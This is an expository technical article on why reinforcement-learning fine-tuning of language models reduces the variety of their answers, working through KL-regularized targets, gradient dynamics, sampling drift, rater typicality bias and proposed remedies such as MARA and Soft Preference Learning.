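The formula also does not include the distance between answers. The valleys of a rugged landscape therefore don't affect the target, although they do affect a search that moves in small steps. The ratio of A's share to D's would be the same whether the two were side by side or separated by a hundred bad answers. So the number of peaks is a poor guide to how much variety the objective preserves. The base probabilities and the spread of the peaks' heights relative to β matter more.

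In a real model, each of these answers stands for many texts. When several wordings of a joke earn the same reward, the sum of their base probabilities replaces the single probability in the formula. A joke that the base model tells in fifty ways therefore gets more probability than an equally good joke that it tells in only two, if all the wordings are about equally probable.

### When every correct answer earns the same

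Pass-or-fail rewards are the clearest case of equal peaks. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target approaches what he calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed. In his example, a base model gives five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their original proportions. It is closer to the base model in KL divergence than any other distribution that contains only correct answers.

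The β needed for a given target accuracy depends on the base model's accuracy. For a target of 90%, a base model that is right 10% of the time needs a β of about 0.23, and one that is right half the time needs about 0.45. A base model already at 90% needs no tuning. The same β can therefore correspond to very different target accuracies in two experiments, so Dymetman recommends choosing the desired accuracy and calculating β from it.

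These results call for some care in reading the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the conference version of their paper. In it, they repeat the preprint's argument that the objective works against variety "by construction", because common settings, including weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards, tend to give targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. With equal rewards, this happens only if the base model already strongly favours one correct answer. The target removes the wrong answers, which lowers the overall variety of the outputs, but it keeps the base model's balance among the correct answers, so they are no less varied than before. With unequal rewards and a small β, the target can concentrate on one answer even if the base model gave several good ones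 equally often.

### Levelling the peaks

If the target lacks variety, one remedy is to change the rewards until it has more. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer and leaves the rewards below it alone. Among the answers above the threshold, it picks the one with the highest base probability as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives a new reward:

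$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Good answers get a larger bonus the rarer they are in the base model, so that all of them have the same probability in the target. In the table's example with peaks of 0.9 and 1.0, a threshold of 0.9 makes A the anchor. At β = 0.1, D's reward becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × log 4, or about 1.04, and A and D each get half of the probability.

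At β = 0.01, the same calculation lowers D's reward from 1.0 to 0.91, again making the two answers equally probable. MARA therefore does not favour the better of two good answers, and its results depend on where the threshold is set. This suits tasks with a pass-or-fail check. For tasks with a reward model, the researchers suggest counting the top-scoring part of each batch as good, so the standard depends on what the model happened to produce. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so a joke with many acceptable wordings would still get a larger share than a joke with few. Its practical advantage is that it needs no separate model to judge whether two answers differ.

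### Printing 1 or 2

To test this on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They trained the model both with ordinary rewards and with MARA, using several values of β and several random seeds.

Most runs earned nearly the full reward, but all except one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

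The repair evidently helps, but the target does not fully explain the collapse. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps them in the same ratio as the base model. If the base model gave 1 in 70% of its valid answers, a perfectly tuned model would do the same. A tuned model that prints only 1 matches the target only if the base model almost never printed 2. A run that settles on 2 cannot match the target at all, because the base model's more frequent answer stays more frequent under the target. Something in the training must have widened the gap in probability between two answers with equal reward.

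### The direction of the divergence

A rival explanation is that variety falls because of the kind of divergence that training minimises. The objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, D_KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own outputs. It penalises a model heavily for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, but only mildly for omitting likely ones, so it has a reputation for settling on one mode. The forward divergence, D_KL(π*‖π), averages over the target's outputs and penalises omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse divergence and proposes a training method that approximates the forward one.

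GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast matters only when the model cannot match the target. If the model is a single bell curve and the target has two humps, minimizing the reverse divergence places the curve on one hump, while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it over both. If the model can set the probability of each output separately, minimizing either divergence leads to the full two-humped target. On this view, a large language model is flexible enough that the target's shape matters more than the choice of divergence.

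The outcome depends on how flexible language models are, and Dymetman is less confident of their flexibility. A model that generates text token by token can easily memorise one correct answer, but to match the filtered model it must coordinate its choices across every possible continuation. For some combinations of base model and check, no token-by-token model can match the filtered model. In that case, a small β favours whichever reachable model is most often correct, which may be one that produces very few different answers.

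Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model in training has access only to the previous token, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, the best model he found gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of them. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the other six correct sequences. Actual language models have access to all the preceding text, so the example shows that the mechanism is possible but not how much it affects them. He calls the general conclusion a qualitative prediction.

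Another proposal keeps the reward and reverses the penalty, so that the objective subtracts β D_KL(π_ref‖π). This changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new one:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards still keep their base ratio. For the peaks of 0.9 and 1.0 at β = 0.01, this target gives about 4% to A and 96% to D. D still dominates, but much less than under the ordinary penalty, which leaves A with about 0.02%.

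### Chat models stop short of the target

GX-Chen and colleagues also tuned a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts from real conversations and a learned reward model. They compared GRPO with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others. They measured variety by sampling ten answers to each prompt in a set from NoveltyBench and counting the groups of equivalent answers.

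The ten answers fell into an average of 4.01 groups before this tuning, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO. With standard errors of about 0.25, neither drop is distinguishable from chance. The average distance in meaning between answers fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.193 for both algorithms, while variety of wording rose. MARA raised the number of groups to 4.14 with the ordinary penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one, and it scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. It did not restore the distance in meaning, which was 0.186 with the ordinary penalty and 0.193 with the reversed one.

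The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary tuning causes collapse in chat. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through its developer's post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began.

The result also suggests that training can stop far from the target. The average reward rose from about 11 to about 15, so differences of a point between answers are probably common. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the base model's ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 22,000 for a one-point difference in reward. A model that matched this target would give nearly the same answer every time on many prompts, but the tuned models still gave about four kinds of answer in every ten responses. Korbak and colleagues' result describes what training approaches as it converges, whereas in practice developers stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises this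 kind of doubt about their result and argues that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

In other experiments the penalty makes a large difference, including where the target formula implies it should make none. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with several correct answers that all earn the same reward. They measured variety as the average originality of the correct answers. Under the target formula, this average stays at its base value for every β above zero.

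The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six values of the penalty weight β from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over three tasks, a larger β preserved more variety among correct answers but lowered the chance of finding a correct one in eight attempts. On a planning task involving ingredients, the model's variety started at 0.91, fell to zero after training without a penalty, and was 0.93 after training with β = 0.3. On algebra problems, the same β left a variety of 0.10, and the model solved 21% of the problems in eight attempts, compared with 82% for the team's method. The proportions of equally rewarded answers in the target do not depend on β, so the penalty must have preserved variety on the planning task by changing the course of training.

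## Why training can drop one of several equally good answers

The target distribution keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as the base model, but training dropped some of them in the 1-or-2 task and in D'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments. To see why, we need to follow training step by step.

### Selection among answers

Biologists describe natural selection among competing types with the replicator equation, which *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) credits to Taylor and Jonker (1978). If p_i is the share of type i in a population and f_i is its fitness, then

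$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=\sum_j p_j f_j$$

A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when its fitness is below average. Its growth is also proportional to its current share, because a type with more members has more offspring.

For a language model, the types are answers and fitness is reward. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The base model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a check assigns a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the wrong one. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B are each 0.4 above it and C is 0.6 below. Under the replicator equation, A gains probability at a rate of 0.16 and B at 0.08, while C loses 0.24. A gains twice as much as B but was twice as common to begin with, so their ratio stays at two to one. Once C has disappeared, the model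 gives A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The target distribution approaches the same split as β goes to zero.

If training worked exactly like this, equally good answers would coexist forever.

### How gradient ascent favours the leader

Training does not copy answers. In the simplest mathematical description, each answer has an adjustable score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i)/Σe^(z_j). Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive what follows for the ratio between two answers:

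$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i a_i,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here a_i is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average. The factor p_i appears because an answer that makes up 40% of samples receives twice as many updates as one that makes up 20%. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio would change at the rate a_i − a_j, so it would stay constant for two answers with equal rewards. Gradient ascent multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, so the ratio shifts toward the more common of two equally good answers.

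In the example, A's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.08. The advantage of a correct answer here equals the probability of the wrong one, so the general rate is (p_A − p_B) × p_C. This rate increases as A's lead grows, but decreases as wrong answers become less likely.

After about 9 units of time, A has 72%, B has 20% and C has 8%. After about 33 units, A has 84%, B has 14% and C has 2%. B then declines so slowly that it takes roughly 10,000 units to fall to 1%. B would disappear in the limit, but a developer would have stopped training long before then.

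Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) separately prove the same effect in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. If rewards are not all equal, a lead among the best options keeps widening under plain gradient ascent. Their proof follows the quantity e^(−z) for each option, which gets smaller as the option's score z rises. For two options A and B with equal rewards, the difference between these quantities never changes. If A leads, its quantity is the smaller one, and as it falls towards zero, the ratio of B's quantity to A's grows without limit.

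The effect disappears under the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. This removes the extra factor of p_i and restores the replicator equation. Each small step then multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηa), where η is the step size and a is the answer's advantage, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A and B have the same advantage, so they get the same multiplier and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

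The next table compares the two kinds of gradient for three base models, once the wrong answer has fallen to 2%. In all three models, A starts out twice as common as B.

| Base model (A, B, C) | Plain gradient (A, B, C) | Natural gradient (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 74%, 24%, 2% | 65%, 33%, 2% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 84%, 14%, 2% | 65%, 33%, 2% |
| 4%, 2%, 94% | 94%, 4%, 2% | 65%, 33%, 2% |

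The plain gradient widens the gap most when the base model is usually wrong, because there are more errors to remove and A keeps gaining on B while they are being removed. Actual training follows neither column exactly, because it adjusts weights that all answers share rather than a separate score for each one.

### Competition among correct answers in GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply this kind of analysis to GRPO with verifiable rewards. They group the possible outputs for a prompt into modes, such as different ways of solving a problem, and treat each mode as a type in a population. Let w be the total probability of wrong modes and y_i the share of correct mode i among correct outputs. With a perfect check, the shares follow

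$$\frac{dy_i}{dt}=\kappa\,y_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j y_j^2\Big),\qquad \kappa=\eta\sqrt{w(1-w)}$$

This is a replicator equation in which each correct mode's fitness is its own share. All correct modes get the same reward, so they differ only in their shares. A mode grows if its share is above Σy², the chance that two random correct outputs use the same mode. In the example, A has 2/3 of the correct answers and B has 1/3. The threshold is 5/9, so A grows and B shrinks.

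The wrong modes follow the same equation with the sign reversed, so they become more equal as they decline. Their total probability falls no matter how the correct modes divide their share, though it falls faster when a few modes dominate. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, but in this model that changes only the speed. Starting from 40%, 20% and 40%, GRPO passes through the same probabilities as the plain gradient.

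In the paper's analysis, a check that makes mistakes slows both learning and the competition among correct modes, but doesn't change the outcome as long as it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If it passes both equally often, training stops moving the model in any systematic direction. The researchers tested part of this by adding errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when the check still passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it passed incorrect programs more often.

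### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues go further and claim that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal, but their own theorem has an exception for a flat landscape. There, every answer's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and no probability changes. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% will continue to do so. Barzdukas and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that rewards are not all equal.

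The abstract and the theorem also give different rates. According to the abstract, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes linearly with their difference in reward, which would leave equally rewarded answers in their original ratio, as the replicator equation does. The theorem includes the additional probability factors, and only this version supports the claim about equally good answers. According to the abstract, the linear relationship also makes ratios diverge exponentially. In the example with A and B, however, the ratio eventually grows only as the square root of time, because the advantages shrink as errors disappear.

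Sinha and colleagues also say that the result holds regardless of KL regularization. But the theorem assumes that training maximizes only the average reward, and a KL penalty changes that objective by subtracting β log(p_i/π_ref,i) from each answer's reward. Once A has grown relative to B, A's effective reward is lower than B's, which works against A's lead. A larger β resists departures from the base ratio more strongly, which may explain why D'Aliberti and colleagues preserved more variety when β was larger.

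### Symmetric peaks and a repair

Sinha and colleagues tested their account on grids with several equally high peaks. An agent starts in one corner, and at each step it either increases one coordinate by 1 or stops and collects the reward for its position. The two-dimensional grid has four symmetric peaks, and the four-dimensional one has sixteen. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on a single peak, even though its objective included a bonus for varied behaviour.

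Another experiment used two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Training could similarly favor jokes that can be worded in many ways.

Their fix, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by the fraction of samples in the group that give that answer. Suppose 12 of 16 sampled jokes are about mugging, 4 are about depresso, and each receives a reward of 1. Ordinary GRPO makes no change, because every reward equals the average. After scaling, the mugging jokes get 1.33 each and the depresso jokes get 4 each. The average is now 2, so training makes the mugging jokes less likely and the depresso jokes more likely.

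On the two-dimensional grid, which has four peaks, the repair reduced the distance to a distribution proportional to reward by 89%, from 0.028 to 0.003. It helped clearly less on the four-dimensional grid, which has sixteen peaks, where the distance fell by 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The raw distances are comparable only within one grid, because the larger one has many more cells.

The method worked better on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles with several valid solutions. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the fraction of valid solutions that appeared across its samples. This fraction rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with the new method on causal puzzles, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The gain depends on having enough samples to estimate frequencies. With groups of four samples, the model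 found only 18% of the causal solutions, and larger groups did not steadily improve the result.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, measured the loss of variety in larger models trained on mathematics without a KL penalty. They clustered the correct solutions among 16 samples by similarity of meaning. GRPO reduced the average number of clusters from 2.35 to 1.97 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in a 14-billion-parameter one, even though accuracy rose and there were more correct solutions to cluster. A bonus for rare clusters raised the averages to 6.40 and 10.25. It also improved the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 46% to 54%. Automatic clusters can reflect wording as well as method, but these results are evidence against the idea that a model must give up variety to become more accurate.

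### Losing answers by chance

The equations so far describe average behaviour, but each training step uses only a few samples. If a model tells four coffee jokes equally often, a group of 16 samples contains exactly four of each only 1.5% of the time. One joke will usually appear more often by luck and receive more updates. *Rate or Fate?* compares this to genetic drift, the random change in the shares of types in a finite population. The random part of an update shrinks with the square root of the group size, so making the group four times as large halves it.

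The reward does not reverse such changes, because the best answers all score the same, as in Dymetman's pass-or-fail case. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that these equal scores and chance in sampling together cause collapse. A learned reward could have the same problem if several answers tied for the highest score.

Lochab and colleagues trained a small artificial model with three correct outputs. When one of them started with a higher probability than the others, it came to dominate. When all outputs started with equal probability, GRPO still converged on one correct output, and chance determined which. An initial lead combined with chance could also explain the 1-or-2 task. The base model's preference for 1 would usually lead training to converge on 1, but chance early in training could make it converge on 2 instead.

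Training is especially likely to drop rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 samples. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. An answer that doesn't appear gets no direct update, and it loses probability as training raises the scores of other correct answers. Once an answer falls well below one expected appearance per group, it is very unlikely to recover in a training run of ordinary length. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at that point, but this isn't strictly true, because a rare answer can still appear and receive a positive update.

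Unlike genetic drift, which continues even when all types in a population are equally fit, drift in GRPO requires differences in reward. If the check is reliable, a group of only correct answers has no such differences and causes no update, so chance can shift the balance between correct answers only when the group also contains wrong ones. A flat landscape has no differences in reward either, so GRPO doesn't drift there. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, does not compare rewards with a group average in its basic form. It raises the probability of whatever it samples, so chance alone can eliminate answers even when all rewards are equal.

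This suggests that easy prompts should lose little variety, as in the table of base models. But according to Lochab and colleagues, Plyusov and colleagues found the strongest concentration on prompts with high success rates, so the simple model evidently leaves out something that matters in practice.

To counter this loss of variety, Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven shares among correct answers. They tested it on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. Compared with GRPO, it raised the chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, averaged across five mathematics benchmarks. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt hardly changed for the two larger models but fell by 2 points for the smallest. Like MARA, the method works with the probabilities of individual texts, so it may still favour solutions that can be worded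 in many ways.

Training can also aim for something other than equal shares. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) aims for the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which preserves the base model's imbalances as well as its variety.

### From single answers to strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study the loss of whole strategies, which they define by how solutions respond to training. For each sampled solution, they calculate the change in the model's weights that would make it more likely. If two of these changes point in similar directions, training on one solution also makes the other more likely. Solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other in this way and respond nearly identically to updates from all the other sampled solutions. In a test on mathematics problems, solutions that used the same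 recognisable method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods.

Their main theorem is that GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, put almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. It assumes that the model's accuracy stays between 0 and 1 and that step size and solution length fall within certain ranges. A learning rate of one in a million and solutions of 1,000 tokens would fit. A second theorem shows that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. This second theorem agrees with the formula for the target distribution, but it does not apply to two strategies with equal rewards, because the lead is then zero.

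They also argue that losing strategies eventually destroys accuracy, because a model needs a minimum number of strategies to solve varied problems. In their experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under five different methods, two of which included a penalty. They avoided the drop by prompting the model with different solution methods during training and balancing its progress on each. But these prompts also give the model extra information about how to solve the problems, so the improvement does not establish that lost strategies caused the drop. In the *G2RPO* experiments, the number of clusters fell while accuracy rose.

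### From automatic checks to learned preferences

All the language-model experiments in this section used verifiable rewards, but the theorem of Sinha and colleagues holds for any fixed set of rewards, including scores from a reward model. Such scores rarely tie exactly, but an answer's popularity can outweigh a small difference in quality.

Suppose a common coffee joke has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.9, a rare one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1.0, and the rest are bad jokes with no reward. The average reward is 0.55. Under the plain gradient, the common joke's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and the rare joke's at 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so the common joke's lead grows even though its reward is lower. The rare joke begins to catch up only after most of the bad jokes have gone, and by then it may be so rare that it recovers very slowly. If its probability had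 fallen to 1%, the log-ratio of the two jokes' probabilities would move in its favour by only 0.002 per unit of time. Under the natural gradient, the rare joke would gain on the common one from the start.

Preference tuning usually includes a KL penalty, which limits how much more likely a popular answer can become than the others, but several of these experiments had none. Basic DPO trains on stored pairs of answers, so a joke doesn't receive more updates when the model starts producing it more often. The results about sampling therefore don't apply directly to DPO.

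With GRPO, a learned reward can make the problem worse, because the algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group of jokes with scores of 2.00 and 2.01 therefore produces nearly the same advantages as a group with scores of 0 and 1. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even if a difference of 0.01 is meaningless, training favours the same joke at every step. A nearly flat reward landscape may therefore reduce variety, even though an exactly flat one does not.

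## How human judgements reshape the landscape

The calculations so far took the rewards as given. But learned rewards depend on human choices, so the reward landscape can have a different shape from the task's. Equally good coffee jokes can get different rewards because one sounds more familiar or slightly more people like it. A joke that many people find acceptable can also get a higher reward than the jokes that each of them likes best.

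### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the coffee jokes, argue that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and base their argument on older findings in psychology. For example, people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. A rater who finds two jokes equally funny would therefore tend to choose the one that sounds more like other jokes.

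Their measure of typicality is the base model's log-probability, which is high for conventional text. The reward then has two parts:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, its height on the task landscape, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper also includes a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare those answers.

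In the target distribution, an answer's share is proportional to its base probability times e^(r/β). The bias contributes a factor of e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the base probability already in the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

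On a flat task, r_true is the same for every answer, so it cancels too. This leaves the base distribution raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 92%, 7% and 1%. The average originality of the outputs falls from 0.62 to 0.15. Without the bias, the target on a flat task like this one would be the base model's own probabilities.

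Typicality bias therefore turns a flat task landscape into a reward landscape that rises towards the base model's most probable answer. On a rugged task with equally high peaks, it likewise gives the most reward to the peak that is most probable under the base model. This happens only if the base model gives some of these answers higher probability than others, because raising equal probabilities to any power leaves them equal.

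The bias also makes it harder for a better but rarer answer to become the most probable one. For a rare joke to be as probable as a common one in the target, its real quality must be higher by (α + β) times the log of the ratio of their base probabilities. If the common joke is five times as probable in the base model and β is 0.1, the rare joke needs a lead of 0.16 when raters have no bias. With α at 0.4, which makes γ equal to 5, it needs a lead of 0.80.

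### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the typicality gap between two answers from one standard deviation below its average to one above raises the more typical answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

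However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A more typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, and raters may prefer it for that reason. Part of the estimated bias could therefore belong in r_true.

The team then tested five base models on four more preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was lowest, at 52% to 56%, for human comparisons of summaries. These tests did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

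It is also hard to tell how much variety a bias of this size would remove. The HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0285 on the total. At β = 0.1, this gives a γ of about 1.3, so three jokes with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would shift only to about 55%, 28% and 17%. At β = 0.01, γ is about 3.9 and the most common joke gets 86%. For longer answers, γ is closer to 1. The bias may well be real and widespread, but on these figures it produces a severe collapse only when the KL penalty is weak.

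Collecting more comparisons would not remove the raters' bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the reward model has then learned exactly what raters prefer.

### Small majorities

Even raters with no taste for the familiar can reduce variety if slightly more of them favour one answer. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one joke to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the jokes' scores is log(p/(1−p)). If the base model tells both equally often, their ratio in the target distribution is

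$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a joke that 60% of raters prefer makes up 98% of the outputs. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, the choice of an 80% majority makes up 99.9999% of the outputs.

This happens even though the reward model has recorded the vote correctly. A vote measures how many people prefer an answer, but the objective treats the result as a difference in quality. Even if two jokes were each perfect for the people who like them, the one with 60% support would have a peak 0.41 points higher.

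Slocum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In their imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are divided among three other policies. A model that gives the most popular answer 99% of the time misrepresents what people think. On factual questions, amplifying the majority can help, because if raters disagree only because some of them make mistakes, the majority is probably right.

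### Separating the two parts of the penalty

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy and cross-entropy terms of the KL penalty separate weights, written τ and β here:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\tau H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. The target becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

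Setting τ equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Setting τ to 1 makes each output's frequency proportional to its share of the vote when the base probabilities are equal, so a joke that 60% of raters prefer makes up 60% of the outputs. Intermediate values act like a sampling temperature of τ/β applied to whole texts. This preserves the ranking of texts by probability, whereas ordinary temperature is applied token by token and can make a less probable text overtake a more probable one.

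The same change could counteract typicality bias. With the biased reward, the new target raises the base probability to the power (α + β)/τ, so setting τ to α + β would bring the exponent back to 1. Slocum and colleagues did not design their method for this purpose, and a developer would need to know α to set τ correctly.

A high τ also weakens the base model's tendency to produce fluent text. At τ = 1 and β = 0.1, a garbled text with a millionth of a fluent one's base probability would be only about four times less likely, unless the reward model gave it a lower score. In practice, the researchers got the best results with values of τ between β and 1. They suggest that one reason may be random errors in the preference data, which proportional outputs would reproduce.

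To test Soft Preference Learning on chat, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and compared it with DPO. Across all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the token temperature of the DPO model. Against a wider set of sampling methods, it did better in six of the nine. Quality still fell as τ increased, but the outputs never became mostly nonsense.

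Soft Preference Learning also helped on hard mathematics problems, which have one correct answer but often several ways to reach it. If 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a model tuned in the usual way may keep trying the first even when only the second works. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

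A third test checked whether each model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The DPO model was more overconfident than the model it started from, and raising τ corrected this with little change in accuracy. These results support the claim that ordinary tuning concentrates probability too much. They do not show how much of the lost variety came from majorities, because a larger τ flattens the target regardless of what caused the differences in reward.

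### Readers with different favourites

Raters who vote between two jokes may have strong and opposite tastes, which the result of the vote doesn't show. Gabora suggested that artistic peaks may lie in different places for different people, but a single reward model has to fit one landscape to all of them.

Suppose Ana and Ben rank four coffee jokes. Ana likes the mugging joke best, then the gap-year joke, then a pun about an espresso being a good shot, and the depresso joke least. Ben likes the depresso joke best and the mugging joke least, but he agrees with Ana that the gap-year joke is better than the espresso pun. Developers collect every possible comparison from both readers. In every pair, each joke wins half of the comparisons, except that the gap-year joke always beats the espresso pun.

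Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives the gap-year joke a score of 0.53, the two favourites 0 and the espresso pun −0.53. If the base model produces all four jokes equally often, the target at β = 0.1 gives the gap-year joke 99% of the outputs and each favourite about 0.5%. The reward landscape's only peak is at a joke that is no reader's favourite, even though each reader's own landscape peaks at a favourite.

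This compromise can be better or worse than variety, depending on how much readers like each joke. Suppose each reader gives their favourite 10 points, the gap-year joke 7, the espresso pun 5 and their least favourite 2. Always telling the gap-year joke scores 7 with both readers, while alternating between the two favourites scores an average of 6. If the gap-year joke scored only 5 and the espresso pun 4, alternating would be better. Both cases produce the same rankings, and therefore the same comparisons, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. Variety is also more useful to a reader who can ask again, because a model that alternates will soon tell that reader's favourite.

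Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the general problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which standard they applied. They prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. If a comparison of a joke with itself counts as a tie, the gap-year joke in the example has a Borda count of 5/8, each favourite has 1/2 and the espresso pun has 3/8.

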